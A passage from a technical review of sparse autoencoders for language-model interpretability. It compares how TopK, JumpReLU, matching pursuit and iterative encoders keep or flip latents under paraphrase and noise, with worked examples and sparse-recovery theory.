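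The studies' results on width also differ. The Gemma SAEs with 65,000 latents had average sensitivities of 0.92 to 0.94, compared with 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Huang and colleagues tested only widths from 3,072 to 12,288, which may be too narrow a range to show the effect.

Crowding near the cutoff does not explain the results well. When Huang and colleagues increased the widest SAE's training text from 200,000 to 10 million tokens, the near-cutoff share fell from 66.5% to 54.0%. If crowding caused the flips, rare latents should have become more stable, but the share that stayed active fell from 79.3% to 58.5%. Adding a training penalty that widened the gap at the cutoff halved the near-cutoff share, yet the share of rare latents that stayed active fell further, to 42.8%, and the reconstruction error quadrupled. An SAE for Qwen2.5-1.5B had a near-cutoff share of 74.4%, yet 92.9%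 of its rare latents stayed active. The Qwen comparison is weak evidence because scores in different models are on different scales, but the other two results come from the same layer of GPT-2. The gap between the kth and (k+1)th scores describes only one place in the ranking, not each latent's margin, which is its own distance from the cutoff.

Two aspects of the experiment limit how far these results apply to ordinary use. Nearly three-quarters of the working latents in the SAE with k = 128 were active on fewer than 0.5% of activations, so the averages for rare latents leave them out. The experiment also averaged activations over whole texts, which produces vectors unlike those the SAE learned to reconstruct. A feature present on one token out of 64 contributes only a sixty-fourth of its strength to the average, which could push its latent towards the cutoff. One possible sign of this distortion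 is that 45% of the active rare latents stayed active when Huang and colleagues replaced the paraphrase with one of an unrelated text, although none of them is active on more than 5% of ordinary activations.

Lowering k to get more stable latents risks making them represent mixtures of features, and such latents are of little use even if they stay on under paraphrase. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports that an SAE allowed fewer active latents than there are active features learns atoms that mix correlated features. On artificial data with an average of 11 active features, an SAE limited to 5 active latents had a squared error of 2.73 with mixed atoms and 4.88 with the correct ones, so training favours the wrong dictionary.

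### Training latents to keep their rank

Huang and colleagues also tried to repair the problem during training. For each latent active on an original text, they added a penalty if its score on the paraphrase did not clear the strongest rejected competitors:

penalty = max(0, 0.01 − (aᵢ(h′) − B))

where B is a smoothed average of the eight scores just below the cutoff on the paraphrase. The penalty vanishes once the latent scores at least 0.01 above B. The SAE still learns to reconstruct ordinary activations at the same time.

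On the texts used to choose the settings, the share of rare latents that stayed active rose from 58.5% to 70.7%, and all 16 settings tested gave some improvement. On 1,712 held-out pairs, the share rose from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no change in reconstruction error. The near-cutoff share stayed at about 54%, which is further evidence that crowding was not the problem.

The method did not transfer reliably. It gained 1.7 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B but brought no improvement on Gemma 2 9B, where the share went from 64.7% to 63.9%.

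Even on GPT-2, it is doubtful that the repaired latents follow meaning more closely. In a separate measurement, the share of rare latents that stayed active on the true paraphrase rose from 69.0% to 75.5%, but the share that stayed active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text also rose, from 45.2% to 50.7%, so the difference grew by only one point. The penalty discourages latents from switching off on paraphrases but has no term that discourages them from staying on for other text, so training can lower it by making latents easier to activate in general. That reduces flips without making the code more accurate, much as ReLU did in the plane.

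### Adding noise to the scores

A paraphrase changes the activation, so some of the resulting flips may be correct. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* reports an experiment that keeps the activation fixed. Its SAEs add random noise to every score before the activation rule selects latents, during both training and testing. Encoding the same activation twice with fresh noise shows how many of the selected latents stay the same.

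The experiment compares TopK and JumpReLU with BatchTopK, which pools the scores from a batch of B activations and keeps the k × B highest. The number of active latents can therefore vary from one activation to the next. All the SAEs have 2,048 latents and read a one-layer language model, with a target of 256 active latents. Converted from the overlap measure in the study, these are the approximate shares of active latents that two passes had in common:

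| Initial noise (standard deviation) | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45% | 35% | 83% |
| 0.135 | 29% | 23% | 84% |
| 0.607 | 14% | 14% | 42% |

Two random selections of 256 latents would share 12.5% of their latents, so TopK and BatchTopK were selecting almost at random at the highest noise level. This happened because the scores were very close together. In a TopK SAE trained without noise, the typical gap between the 256th and 257th scores was 0.0001, so even the lowest noise level was hundreds of times larger than the gap.

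JumpReLU was far more stable than TopK. With k fixed at 256, TopK has to cut off at the 256th score even when dozens of others are nearly tied with it. This result seems to contradict the example in the plane, but that example had only three latents and a gap of 0.2 at the cutoff.

A threshold alone does not explain JumpReLU's advantage either. BatchTopK in effect applies one threshold to a whole batch, and it was no more stable than TopK. After training, according to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, researchers replace BatchTopK's batch selection with a single global threshold. JumpReLU instead has a separate threshold for each latent, which training can adjust to that latent's scores and to the noise. The encoders also learned different weights, so the trained SAEs differ in more than their selection rule. The TopK version also selected scores by magnitude, which lets strongly negative noise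 bring in latents whose own score is zero. In one such SAE, these latents made up 24% of the selection.

The rules differed less in accuracy than in stability. At the lowest noise level, JumpReLU reconstructed 78% of the variance and TopK 75%. Among the JumpReLU SAEs with close to the intended number of active latents, reconstruction ranged from 68% to 79%, while the overlap between passes hardly changed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that, without noise, JumpReLU and BatchTopK were almost equally good at detecting the known features in SynthSAEBench when 20 or 25 latents were active. At least in this one small model, two rules can be about equally accurate on clean scores and still respond very differently when those scores are disturbed.

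### What a thin margin means

At least some latents near the cutoff should switch off, so the cutoff is not always to blame for a flip. A latent with a thin margin may track a feature that is only weakly present. If a text barely touches on a subject, a paraphrase may drop it, and the latent should then switch off. Alternatively, the feature may be absent and interference may have carried the latent's score over the threshold, in which case switching off corrects an error. Gao and colleagues found evidence that TopK SAEs have fewer spurious activations than ReLU ones, which they attribute to the removal of weak activations.

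The link between margins and dropouts also provides little evidence about causes. Huang and colleagues point out that a latent drops out exactly when its margin falls by more than the margin's original size. This is true whether the feature weakened, interference changed, or a competing latent's score rose. If scores with small and large margins move by similar amounts, those with small margins will cross the cutoff more often, whatever the cause.

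The JumpReLU figures for Gemma suggest how far the scores moved. In each of the four groups with the thinnest margins, the average score fell by about 0.4. Part of this fall is a selection effect, because the groups contain only latents that were above their thresholds on the original text. Individual scores moved much more than the average did. If the movements in each group are roughly normally distributed, an approximation that Huang and colleagues also use, the dropout rates in three of these four groups imply a standard deviation of about 1 to 1.4, at least ten times the average margin in the group closest to the threshold. The paraphrases therefore moved even the scores near the threshold substantially, and the threshold determined which movements counted as flips.

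Something else must cause the score to move. Bolik and colleagues saw adjectives switch off some latents, but a score near zero isn't enough to tell what lowered it. The threshold's effect can still be tested separately from the latent's strength. In a TopK SAE, all the latents selected on one activation share the same cutoff, so those with the thinnest margins also have the lowest scores. In a JumpReLU SAE, two latents can both score 5 while one has a threshold of 4.9 and the other a threshold of 1. If the latent with the higher threshold drops out more often across many such pairs, even though both scores move by similar amounts, the threshold is contributing to the flips. If latents with equal scores drop out equally often whatever their thresholds, the margin is mostly a proxy for how strongly the latent was initially active.

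## Iterative sparse inference and matching pursuit

A one-pass encoder leaves cross-talk between latents in its scores. Iterative methods reduce it by subtracting what the current code already reconstructs, then scoring the latents again. If cross-talk causes many of the flips, these methods should prevent them.

### Matching pursuit

Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang introduced matching pursuit for signal processing in 1993. The algorithm builds a code one latent at a time and keeps track of the residual r, the part of the activation that the code does not yet explain. With unit-length atoms, it works as follows:

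1. Start with r = h and every latent at zero.
2. Take the inner product of r with every atom, and pick the atom dⱼ that gives the largest one, s = r·dⱼ.
3. Add s to latent j.
4. Subtract s dⱼ from r.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after k rounds or once r is small enough.

Step 4 lowers the score of every other latent i by s(dⱼ·dᵢ). This is exactly the interference that atom j causes at strength s.

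Take three atoms in three dimensions: d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0) and d₃ = (0.48, 0.36, 0.8). The activation (1, 0.8, 0) contains feature 1 at strength 1 and feature 2 at strength 0.8, but not feature 3.

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on the full activation | 1 | 0.8 | 0.768 |
| After subtracting atom 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.288 |
| After subtracting atom 2 as well | 0 | 0 | 0 |

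An encoder whose weights equal the atoms computes only the scores in the top row. It gives latent 3 a score of 0.768, of which 0.48 comes from feature 1 and 0.288 from feature 2, and it cannot distinguish this from a score produced by feature 3 itself. Matching pursuit removes the 0.48 before it makes its second choice.

### Revising earlier values

Matching pursuit can still get the strengths wrong. If feature 1 is active at strength 1 and feature 3 at 0.5, the activation is (1.24, 0.18, 0.4). Matching pursuit picks atom 1 and gives it the full 1.24, although 0.24 of that comes from feature 3, which leaves too little for latent 3.

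Orthogonal matching pursuit fixes this by refitting. After each new choice, it recalculates the values of all the chosen latents by least squares, which leaves the residual at right angles to every chosen atom. With two latents allowed, three methods find the right pair but give it different values:

| Method | Latent 1 | Latent 3 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, encoder equal to atoms | 1.24 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
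| Matching pursuit | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Solving a least-squares problem in every round is expensive. Gradient pursuit is a cheaper approximation that moves the values of the chosen latents a single step towards the least-squares solution. If S is the set of chosen latents and D_S holds their atoms, the update is

z_S ← z_S + αg, where g = D_Sᵀr and α = ||g||² / ||D_S g||²

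The method uses the step length α that reduces the error most in that direction. It can lower values it set earlier as well as raise them, so it can correct an overestimate like the 1.24.

All three pursuit methods are greedy. They can revise a chosen latent's value, but they don't check whether a different set of latents would have been better.

### ISTA and FISTA

ISTA, the iterative soft-thresholding algorithm, updates all the latents at once. For the sparse coding objective with penalty λ and non-negative codes, each step is

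z ← max(0, z + ηDᵀ(h − Dz) − ηλ/2)

The vector Dᵀ(h − Dz) contains each atom's score on the current residual. The step size η must be small enough for the method to converge, and one over the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD is a safe choice. Each step raises the latents that match the residual and subtracts a small fixed amount from every latent. A latent that switches on early through interference can therefore return to zero later, which greedy methods do not allow.

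This takes time, as the pentagon shows. With only feature 1 active at strength 1, λ = 0.1 and η = 0.4, the code develops like this:

| Step | Latent 1 | Latents 2 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| 21 | 0.93 | 0 |

The neighbouring latents are wrong for 20 steps and are still growing during the first four. Latent 1 then continues towards its final value of 0.95.

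FISTA, which Amir Beck and Marc Teboulle published in 2009, adds momentum. It takes each step from a point slightly beyond the current code, in the direction of the previous move:

y = z_t + β_t(z_t − z_{t−1})

The weight β_t starts at zero and rises towards one. With this weight, FISTA's bound on the gap between the objective and its minimum shrinks as 1/t² after t steps, compared with 1/t for ISTA. In the pentagon, FISTA sets the two false latents to zero at step 11.

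The number of steps is part of the inference rule. If an experiment kept the dictionary fixed and replaced the encoder with ISTA, but stopped after ten steps, the flip count would include flips among latents that a longer run would have removed.

### How far the activation can move

With two latents allowed, TopK and matching pursuit both correctly choose latents 1 and 2 for the earlier activation (1, 0.8, 0). However, the smallest displacement that would make them choose another pair differs greatly between the two methods.

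Under TopK, latent 2 leads latent 3 by only 0.032. The displacement needed for latent 3 to overtake it is

(0.8 − 0.768) / ||d₂ − d₃|| = 0.032 / 1.131 ≈ 0.028

or about 2% of the activation's length. The resulting change in the code is large. Latent 2 drops from about 0.78 to zero, latent 3 jumps from zero to about 0.78, and the squared reconstruction error goes from almost nothing to nearly half of the activation's squared length.

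Matching pursuit is less sensitive because latent 3 scores only 0.288 when the algorithm chooses between it and latent 2. A displacement of 0.14 can make the algorithm pick atom 2 before atom 1, but it still selects the same pair. The pair changes only when the algorithm picks atom 3 first, which takes a displacement of (1 − 0.768) / ||d₁ − d₃|| ≈ 0.23, to an activation of about (0.88, 0.88, 0.18). The algorithm then picks atom 2, and latent 1 switches off.

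That flip is a mistake. It raises the squared error from 0.03 to 0.49, whereas a search through every pair would keep latents 1 and 2 up to a displacement of about 0.43. Orthogonal matching pursuit would flip at the same point as ordinary matching pursuit, because refitting can't affect the choice of the first two atoms.

So far this looks like a clear win for iteration, but a better one-pass encoder beats matching pursuit here. Three atoms that span three dimensions have an inverse, and an encoder that uses it computes these scores from an activation (h₁, h₂, h₃):

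latent 1: h₁ − 0.6h₃

latent 2: h₂ − 0.45h₃

latent 3: 1.25h₃

For (1, 0.8, 0), the scores are also (1, 0.8, 0), with no cross-talk. Under TopK, latent 3 must now close a gap of 0.8, which takes a displacement of 0.8 / √(1² + 1.7²) ≈ 0.41.

| Inference method | Smallest displacement that changes the pair |
|---|---|
| TopK, encoder equal to atoms | 0.028 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.23 |
| TopK, encoder equal to inverse of dictionary | 0.41 |

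One-pass inference is not inherently fragile, because the most and the least fragile methods in the table both use a single linear step followed by TopK. Real SAEs learn their encoder weights separately, so a trained encoder may be much better than the method in the top row. The activation rule also matters. With ReLU instead of TopK, the inverse encoder would leave latent 3 exactly at its threshold, and any displacement that raised h₃ would switch it on.

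The inverse encoder is possible only because this dictionary has no more atoms than dimensions, and so no superposition. With a fourth atom, no linear encoder could remove all the cross-talk, and the failure O'Neill and colleagues proved would be unavoidable.

### Matching pursuit as an encoder

Valérie Costa, Thomas Fel and colleagues built matching pursuit into an SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025). Their MP-SAE encodes an input by running matching pursuit on its own dictionary, so it has no separate encoder matrix. Training adjusts the dictionary's atoms to reduce the error left after the last round.

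The design inherits three guarantees from the original algorithm. After each round, the residual is orthogonal to the atom just chosen. Its squared length also falls by exactly s², so more rounds never make the reconstruction worse. With unlimited rounds, the reconstruction converges to the best approximation that any combination of the atoms can give.

These guarantees all concern reconstruction, and none ensures that the chosen atoms match the model's features or that two nearby activations select the same atoms. The convergence guarantee is also somewhat concerning, because a dictionary that spans the whole space can eventually reproduce any vector, including pure noise.

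MP-SAE also picks the largest signed inner product, whereas Mallat and Zhang's 1993 algorithm picks the largest absolute value, and this difference can produce false latents. In the earlier example with features 1 and 3, two rounds leave latent 1 too high, and its score on the residual is −0.18. The 1993 algorithm would use a third round to lower latent 1 to about 1.06. MP-SAE instead switches on latent 2 at 0.04, although feature 2 is absent, because it picks any positive score over a negative one.

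Costa and colleagues first tested MP-SAE on artificial data with 20 concepts in a two-level hierarchy, where nine concepts could be active only when their parent was. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed feature absorption, with the atoms for child concepts pointing partly towards those of their parents. Matryoshka SAEs sometimes avoided this but made sibling atoms point away from each other. MP-SAE recovered every concept when the correlation between siblings was 0 or 0.3, and did worse at 0.6 and 0.9.

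Removing cross-talk cannot explain that success. The 20 concepts were in 20 dimensions and, in the uncorrelated case, all at right angles, so a one-pass encoder with the right atoms could have read them perfectly. The ordinary SAEs failed because they learned the wrong atoms. MP-SAE may have avoided this because training held the other SAEs to an average of 1.36 active latents, while MP-SAE kept iterating until the residual was small or the set of active latents stopped changing, so there was less benefit in merging a parent and child into one atom.

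On real data, MP-SAE mainly improves reconstruction. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a companion paper by Costa, Fel and colleagues, compares it with ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With 1,000 latents, MP-SAE reconstructed the digits best at every sparsity level tested, with about half as many parameters as the others. With ten latents active, it kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others levelled off. It also explained more variance than ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on four image models, including CLIP and DINOv2. The only language model tested had four layers and about a million parameters.

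Costa and colleagues also compared how much the atoms in each dictionary overlap, using the Babel function. It adds up each atom's absolute inner products with its r closest neighbours and takes the largest total across all atoms. For the three atoms above and r = 2, it is 0.48 + 0.36 = 0.84. MP-SAE's dictionaries had higher Babel scores than those of the one-pass SAEs, but the atoms it used together on any one input overlapped less. *From Flat to Hierarchical* attributes this to the subtraction. The dictionary can contain near-duplicates because subtracting one atom's contribution leaves little for the other to explain.

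Near-duplicate atoms could make flips more common, however. If an activation equals one atom at strength 1, and a second atom has inner product c with it, a displacement of √((1 − c)/2) can cause the second to be chosen instead. This is 0.71 for atoms at right angles but only 0.16 for c = 0.95. Later rounds are also sensitive to small displacements, because they choose atoms using a small residual. If the residual has shrunk to 0.05, a displacement of 0.05 can decide which atom is chosen next. On MNIST, the early rounds tended to pick whole-digit shapes with large values and the later ones pen strokes with smaller values, so we expect the pen strokes to flip more. Costa and colleagues did not compare the codes of nearby inputs, but they caution that a greedy method may be brittle under extreme noise.

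### The cost of serial steps

An MP-SAE with k active latents needs k rounds, which must run one after another. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin (2025) trained several MP-SAEs with 32,000 latents on 300 million tokens, using activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each round took as much computation as the entire encoder of an ordinary SAE. Training took about 24 hours on one GPU, compared with about two for an ordinary SAE, and could take over 100 hours without a cap on the number of rounds. A version with a fixed 85 rounds per activation trained more than three times as fast as the versions that stopped when the residual was small, and its reconstructions were slightly better.

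The amount of computation is less of an obstacle for a frozen-dictionary swap, which needs no training. One can compute the inner products between all pairs of atoms once, then use s(dⱼ·dᵢ) to update the scores without going back to the activation. With 32,000 latents, the table of inner products has about a billion entries.

Chanin also found that the atoms in the sparser MP-SAEs shrank below unit length during training, because the software set their length only at the start. The residual is then no longer guaranteed to be at right angles to the atom just subtracted. An atom of length 0.9 removes only 81% of its own score from the residual, so some cross-talk remains. The error still falls every round, but by a different amount than with unit-length atoms.

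### Gradient pursuit on trained SAEs

An MP-SAE learns its own dictionary, so its results mix the effects of better inference with those of different atoms. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* isolates the effect of inference by keeping the atoms of existing SAEs and replacing their encoders with gradient pursuit, an iterative method. This cut the unexplained variance by only 3 to 5% in SAEs from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with about 60 active latents.

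The study tracks both total error and what it calls nonlinear error, which is the part of the SAE's error that a single linear map fitted to the activation fails to predict. According to the study's fitted curves, as the SAE widens from 16,000 latents to a million, the total unexplained variance falls from about 31% to 22%, but the nonlinear part stays at about 12%.

Gradient pursuit left the nonlinear part of the error almost unchanged, so a weak encoder probably doesn't explain it. The study suggests that the small reduction in total error came from easy corrections, such as raising values that the encoder had set too low.

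This is fairly strong evidence that the one-pass encoder is not what limits reconstruction in these SAEs. It also weakens a suggestion in *From Flat to Hierarchical* that ordinary SAEs leave this variance unexplained because a linear encoder cannot detect the features that account for it. If the atoms for those features were already in the dictionary, gradient pursuit should have found at least some of them. MP-SAE might still do better by learning atoms that an ordinary SAE lacks.

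The implications for flips are weaker, partly because gradient pursuit is greedy and may itself miss good codes. More importantly, two codes can have nearly the same error but use different latents. In the three-atom example, TopK and matching pursuit give the same code for (1, 0.8, 0), with zero error, but one method is eight times as fragile as the other.

### Better reconstruction without truer features

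Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data set, SynthSAEBench, lets researchers check whether MP-SAE's better reconstruction comes from finding the right features. They trained five kinds of SAE on it, each with 4,096 latents, using 200 million samples and repeating every setting with five random seeds. They measured how closely the atoms lined up with the true feature directions and how well each latent detected the feature it matched best.

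MP-SAEs explained the most variance of the five but did poorly on both measures of feature quality. Matryoshka SAEs, by contrast, reconstructed poorly but detected features best, with an F1 score of about 0.88. Supervised classifiers trained on the same activations reached 0.97, so the activations contained enough information to detect the features more accurately. The ranking stayed the same when the correlation between features, how often they were active and the depth of their hierarchy were varied.

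Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the amount of superposition by storing the same 16,384 features in 256 to 1,536 dimensions, with 25 latents active. Since overlap shrinks with the square root of the dimension, a typical feature's inner product with its closest neighbour would fall from roughly 0.26 at 256 dimensions to 0.11 at 1,536. With more overlap, MP-SAEs reconstructed better, although their atoms and latents matched the true features less well, while every other kind of SAE reconstructed worse. They conclude that matching pursuit fits the overlap itself, using whichever atoms happen to point in the right direction.

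This is plausible because the best match among 4,096 random directions captures about 5% of a random vector's squared length in 256 dimensions, but less than 1% in 1,536. Each round of matching pursuit reduces the remaining error through such a match, whether or not the chosen atom represents a feature in the activation. TopK picks all its atoms at once and may count their overlap several times, so it can't benefit from chance matches as reliably. Three-quarters of the features in this test had no latent of their own, which left plenty for later rounds to approximate with other latents.

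Results on Gemma 2 2B agree with those on artificial data. Chanin compared MP-SAEs with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at averages of 85 and 265 active latents. The MP-SAEs reconstructed best at both levels, but they showed much more feature absorption and did noticeably worse on a set of more than 140 classification tasks, whether the classifier could use one latent or 16. The absorption result contradicts the one from the 20-concept hierarchy, but it would be expected if absorption lets an SAE reconstruct more with fewer latents and matching pursuit exploits this well. Chanin trained only a few SAEs and does not consider the analysis rigorous.

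These findings are evidence against MP-SAE as a way to learn a dictionary, but they don't fairly test matching pursuit on a dictionary that is already good, because the trained atoms changed along with the inference method. O'Neill and colleagues found that better search over the true dictionary gave better codes. Training an expressive encoder and a dictionary together is riskier, because it rewards any combination that reduces the error.

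### Fewer steps

If many rounds of subtraction allow overfitting, a few might work better. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, tried changes to SAEs on SynthSAEBench with occasional human guidance. One of its ideas was an encoder based on learned ISTA, which makes an ordinary BatchTopK code and then refines it against the residual. Together with several other changes, this encoder raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, matching the supervised classifiers, and raised the average similarity between atoms and features from 0.78 to 0.84. The encoder itself accounted for a few percentage points. With more than three refinement steps, the SAE explained more variance but its latents tracked the true features less well, as in MP-SAEs.

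In the discussion under that post, another researcher reports an F1 of 0.989 from a single check after encoding. For each active latent, the method subtracts what the other active latents explain, scores the latent on what is left, and drops it if the score is too low. In the three-atom example, the check changes the ReLU scores from (1, 0.8, 0.768) to (0.63, 0.52, 0), so it drops latent 3 and keeps the other two. This removes the cross-talk in one extra pass without greedy choices.

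Both methods were developed by repeatedly trying to raise the score on one benchmark, so part of the gain may be specific to it. On language models, the learned-ISTA encoder failed at the step size that worked best on artificial data. With smaller steps, any benefit was hard to tell from noise.

*Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) keeps the one-pass encoder but adds a learned linear map, which the SAE applies to the activation before taking inner products with the atoms and keeping the k largest. It needs about as much computation as a TopK SAE. On Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small, it beat the existing SAEs in the comparison on the classification tasks in SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, but gained little on a harder collection. In the three-atom example, such a map could put the atoms at right angles to each other, which would reproduce the inverse encoder and its margin of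 0.41. With more atoms than dimensions, no linear map can put them all at right angles, so the activation rule would still have to deal with some cross-talk.

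## Whether the best sparse code is itself stable

An iterative method can bring a code closer to the best one for each activation. But the best code itself sometimes changes when the activation moves slightly, and then a closer code would not stop the flips.

### Two supports that fit equally well

Take four unit-length atoms in three dimensions:

d₁ = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and d₂ = (0.8, −0.6, 0)

d₃ = (0.8, 0, 0.6) and d₄ = (0.8, 0, −0.6)

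Atoms 1 and 2 add up to (1.6, 0, 0), and so do atoms 3 and 4. If a code may use at most two latents, the best code for the activation (1.6, 0.01, 0) uses latents 1 and 2, at 1.01 and 0.99, with no error. For (1.6, 0, 0.01), the best code uses latents 3 and 4, also with no error. The two activations differ by less than 1% of their length, but the best code switches from one pair of strong latents to the other. Searching every possible pair would give the same codes, so better inference cannot prevent the flips.

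A crude encoder that applies ReLU to inner products with the atoms is more stable here. It gives all four latents about 1.28 on both activations, so none of them flips, although the reconstruction is more than twice as long as the activation. The L1 penalty is the same for both pairs because their values have the same sum. Any blend of the two codes is therefore equally good, and ISTA started from zero would converge to one that uses all four latents about equally.

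The underlying problem, as in the pentagon, is that an input can have more than one equally sparse code. *Greed is Good* (Tropp, 2004) states that every combination of m atoms has a unique m-atom code if and only if the smallest linearly dependent set contains more than 2m atoms. In this dictionary the smallest such set has four atoms, so only codes with one active latent are guaranteed to be unique.

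### How many active latents the theory allows

Finding the smallest dependent set in a large dictionary takes far too much computation. The coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms, is easy to compute and gives a cautious substitute. Tropp proved that if an activation is an exact combination of m atoms, and

m < ½(1 + 1/μ)

then that combination is the unique sparsest one. Both orthogonal matching pursuit and basis pursuit, which minimises the L1 norm subject to exact reconstruction, will find it. A coherence of 0.05 allows up to 10 active atoms.

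This is a demanding condition for anything the size of an SAE. An average of 34 features are active at once in SynthSAEBench, so a dictionary matching its features would need a coherence below 0.015. But N atoms in d dimensions have a coherence of at least

√((N − d) / (d(N − 1)))

which is 0.035 for 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions. Even a perfectly arranged dictionary of that size would have a guarantee for only 14 active atoms.

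Trained dictionaries are much further from meeting the condition. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) reports a coherence of 0.99 for TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on Pythia 70M, and 1.00 to three decimal places for Llama 3.1 8B. At 0.99, Tropp's condition covers only a single active atom. A few near-duplicate atoms could account for the high coherence, but the 90th-percentile coherence in the Pythia dictionaries was 0.33, and even a dictionary whose largest overlap was 0.33 would have a guarantee for only two active atoms.

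The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a code that fails it may still be stable. Tropp also gives a sharper test for a particular set of active atoms. In this test, one approximates each inactive atom as closely as possible with a combination of the active ones and sums the absolute values of the coefficients. If the sum is below 1 for every inactive atom, both methods recover the code.

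In the three-atom dictionary used to illustrate matching pursuit, where d₃ = (0.48, 0.36, 0.8), the total for atom 3 is 0.84 when features 1 and 2 are active. This is below 1, so recovery succeeds whatever the strengths of the two features, even though the coherence of 0.48 guarantees recovery only when a single atom is active. In the four-atom dictionary, the closest approximation to atom 3 using atoms 1 and 2 is ½d₁ + ½d₂, so the total is exactly 1 and the test fails.

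### Room for noise

These results assume that the dictionary can reproduce the activation exactly. *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations* (Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten, 2010) notes that requiring an exact fit makes the problem inherently unstable against noise. The usual remedy is to allow reconstruction error up to a set tolerance.

Suppose k features are active, with strengths from a_min to a_max, and that noise then displaces the activation by at most ε. An inactive atom can score at most kμa_max + ε. The weakest active atom scores at least a_min − (k − 1)μa_max − ε. One-step thresholding, which is TopK with encoder weights equal to the atoms, must rank every active atom above every inactive one. It is certain to do so if

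a_min > (2k − 1)μa_max + 2ε

Orthogonal matching pursuit has an easier task. In each round, only one of the remaining active atoms has to score highest, and refitting removes what the chosen atoms explain. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, proved that it selects exactly the right atoms if it stops once the error is down to the noise level and

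a_min(1 − (2k − 1)μ) > 2ε

The condition no longer depends on the largest strength. *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantees of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Chi and Calderbank, 2012) similarly concludes that recovery with high probability depends on the weakest feature's strength relative to the noise, not on how unequal the strengths are.

*Coherence-Based Performance Guarantees for Estimating a Sparse Vector Under Random Noise* (Ben-Haim, Eldar and Elad, 2009) gives a result for L1 minimisation, based on Tropp's work. If k < 1/(3μ) and the penalty suits the noise level, no false latent switches on and every value is within about 4.22ε of the truth, so a feature at least that strong keeps its latent.

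An exhaustive search for the best k-atom code has a bound too. Both the true code and the code it finds fit the noisy activation to within ε, so their reconstructions differ by at most 2ε. Donoho and colleagues' argument then limits the distance between the codes to

2ε / √(1 − (2k − 1)μ)

and no latent stronger than this can disappear.

With five active features, a coherence of 0.05 and a strongest feature of 1, the four methods can tolerate these displacements:

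| Weakest active feature | One-step thresholding | L1 minimisation | Orthogonal matching pursuit | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.275 | 0.237 | 0.275 | 0.371 |
| 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.142 | 0.165 | 0.222 |
| 0.3 | no guarantee | 0.071 | 0.083 | 0.111 |
| 0.1 | no guarantee | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.037 |

Orthogonal matching pursuit has no advantage over thresholding when all five features are equally strong, but it does when strong features accompany weak ones. Thresholding has no guarantee, even without noise, once the weakest feature's strength falls below 0.45, because interference alone could make an inactive atom score higher than the weakest active one. This is the best theoretical case for iteration. But the values in every column shrink as the weakest feature gets weaker, including those for exhaustive search.

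For real SAEs, the noise also includes whatever the dictionary cannot express. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that at least 22% of the variance was unexplained in the Gemma 2 9B SAEs it studied, which corresponds to about 47% of an activation's length. If sixty equally strong atoms at right angles to each other made up the rest of the activation, each would have a strength of about 11% of that length. The guarantees would then cover a worst-case displacement of only half that strength, about 6% of the length, which is far smaller than the unexplained part. They therefore cannot settle whether an SAE's best codes are stable.

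Donoho and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are far too pessimistic for typical cases. They ran 30,000 trials with a dictionary made from two orthonormal bases and up to three active atoms. L1 minimisation recovered the support almost perfectly, while orthogonal matching pursuit did somewhat worse and eventually failed as the noise grew. They scored recovery by how much of the code's energy fell on the true support, so a faint false latent would hardly have lowered the score.

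Random noise is also much less harmful than noise chosen to do damage. Ben-Haim and colleagues show that when k < 1/(3μ), an estimator that knew the true support would have an expected squared error of at most 1.5kσ², where σ² is the noise variance in each dimension. With six active features in 768 dimensions, that is 9σ² out of a total noise power of 768σ². Chosen noise can lie entirely within the span of the active atoms, where even this estimator cannot remove any of it. Li and colleagues found their token edits by search, so the worst case is more relevant to those edits than to random jitter.

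### Codes that change without jumping

Where the best L1 code is unique, it changes continuously, so a latent shrinks to zero before it switches off. It can still change quickly. Luther and Seung (2022), in *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions*, point out that as long as the set A of active latents stays the same, the code is a linear function of the activation. For non-negative codes it is

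z_A = (D_AᵀD_A)⁻¹(D_Aᵀh − λ/2)

where D_A contains the active atoms and λ/2 comes off every entry. If the activation moves along the difference between two active atoms with inner product c, the code moves 1/√(1 − c) times as far. The factor is 1.6 for c = 0.6 and 7.1 for c = 0.98.

Suppose two atoms have an inner product of 0.98 and both latents are active at 0.5. A displacement of 0.1 is enough to turn the activation into atom 1 alone, and accurate inference then switches latent 2 off. An encoder that took inner products with the atoms would score both latents at 0.99 before the change, and at 1 and 0.98 after it, so neither would flip. In this case, closing the amortization gap would make the code more accurate but less stable.

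Luther and Seung tested this on MNIST, using a dictionary with 784 atoms. They ran ISTA for up to 200,000 steps, until the codes were almost exactly optimal. For one digit with 122 active atoms, the most sensitive direction moved the code 6.33 times as far as the image. No two of those atoms had an inner product above about 0.6, so pairwise overlap greatly understated the sensitivity. (Combinations of many atoms can cancel more completely than any pair.)

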